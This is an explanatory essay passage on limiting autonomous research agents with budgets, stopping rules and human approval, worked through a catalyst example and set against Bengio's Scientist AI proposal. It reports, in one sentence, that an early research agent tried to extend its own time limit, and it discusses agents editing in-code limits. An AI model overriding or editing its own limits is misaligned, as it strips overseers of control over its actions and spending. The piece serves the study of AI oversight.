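People can also use an ordinary research agent but limit its inquiry by giving it a question, a budget, a rule for when to stop and a list of experiments that need approval. The agent returns an answer and reports how much doubt remains. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when people use AI as a tool, human experts judge whether a test is worth its cost, but a more autonomous system would have to make that judgement itself. It isn't always possible to estimate a result's value beforehand, so they recommend revising priorities as the work goes on.

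Suppose a company asks an agent to find a better catalyst. Each test costs $5,000, and a new candidate is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $1 million. Once the agent has found one worth $900,000, the next candidate has a 10% chance of being better, and the average improvement would be $50,000. Another test is therefore worth $5,000 on average, the same as its cost, so the company should tell the agent to stop there. Reaching that point takes ten tests on average, or $50,000.

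An agent told to find the best possible catalyst would keep testing. Finding one in the top thousandth would take 1,000 tests on average and cost $5 million, but would add at most another $100,000 in value.

A budget protects the company from bad luck. With a limit of 20 tests, the agent has an 88% chance of finding a catalyst worth at least $900,000. If it finds none, it returns the best one it found, worth about $857,000 on average.

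A catalyst that works in a small test may still break down in a factory. Suppose the one the agent found has an even chance of lasting. Installing it would gain the company $1 million if it lasts and lose $1 million if it doesn't. Each further check costs $5,000 and is right nine times in ten. The agent keeps checking until the numbers of passes and failures differ by a chosen margin. The company then installs the catalyst if there are more passes and rejects it if there are more failures.

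| Margin needed to stop | Chance of the right decision | Average number of checks | Average gain after paying for checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | $395,000 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 | $475,600 |
| 3 | 99.86% | 3.7 | $479,900 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 5.0 | $474,900 |
| 10 | over 99.9999999% | 12.5 | $437,500 |

The company does best with a margin of three. Raising it to four adds about $6,300 to the cost of checking, but the extra accuracy is worth only about $1,200. An agent that wants to be certain would have no reason to stop at three or four. Each increase of one cuts its remaining doubt to about a ninth of what it was, so the doubt never reaches zero. At a margin of 80, the checks would cost $500,000 on average, which is everything the company could expect to gain from the catalyst.

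The wording of the instruction therefore matters. An agent can never completely confirm that it has obeyed "make sure the catalyst lasts". It can much more easily confirm that it has obeyed "stop when the margin reaches three", because it only has to check its own records. A superintelligence with nothing else to do might still check those records repeatedly, like Bostrom's machine with its 32 paperclips. The laboratory should therefore cut off access itself when the budget runs out, rather than rely on a limit in code that the agent can edit. An early research agent tried to extend its own time limit.

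Approving hazardous experiments is harder to get right. Reviewers may know only what the agent tells them about the danger, and someone who gets a hundred requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Simulations can help rule out poor candidates before anyone has to review a physical test. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations this way but not as a replacement for real tests, because many simulations are crude approximations.

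### Speed, usefulness and competition

| Approach | What slows it down | Where it is most useful | What a rival in a hurry might remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | People running the experiments | Explanations, forecasts and checks on other AI systems | The people between a suggestion and an experiment |
| Mentor-guided agent | Waiting for the mentor, especially early on | Tasks that a person can already do safely | The mentor |
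| Bounded inquiry | Reviews and approvals | Practical questions with a recognisable good answer | The approvals |

How much human approval slows research depends on how long each experiment takes. Waiting a day for approval makes each round of a week-long experiment a seventh longer, but it makes each round of a ten-minute simulation 145 times as long. The temptation to remove people from the process will therefore be strongest in computing, including AI research.

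Some developers already want to remove people from most of the research process. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that Sakana's AI Scientist has written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe AI systems that run the whole research loop in automated laboratories.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said agents built on Scientist AI might be more capable than their rivals because they would reason better. Nobody can test this until somebody builds one. LawZero says it is now working on such agents, so it evidently expects people to want systems that can take actions, not only answer questions.

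*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* complains that the proposal does not work out the consequences of success. One consequence is that an excellent Predictor would also be an excellent component of an agent built without the guardrail. Companies can use budgets and approvals now, but they can drop them just as easily if they think a competitor is getting ahead. Bengio and colleagues say that technical solutions alone cannot prevent people from misusing Scientist AI or turning it into an agent, and they also call for legislation and international treaties.
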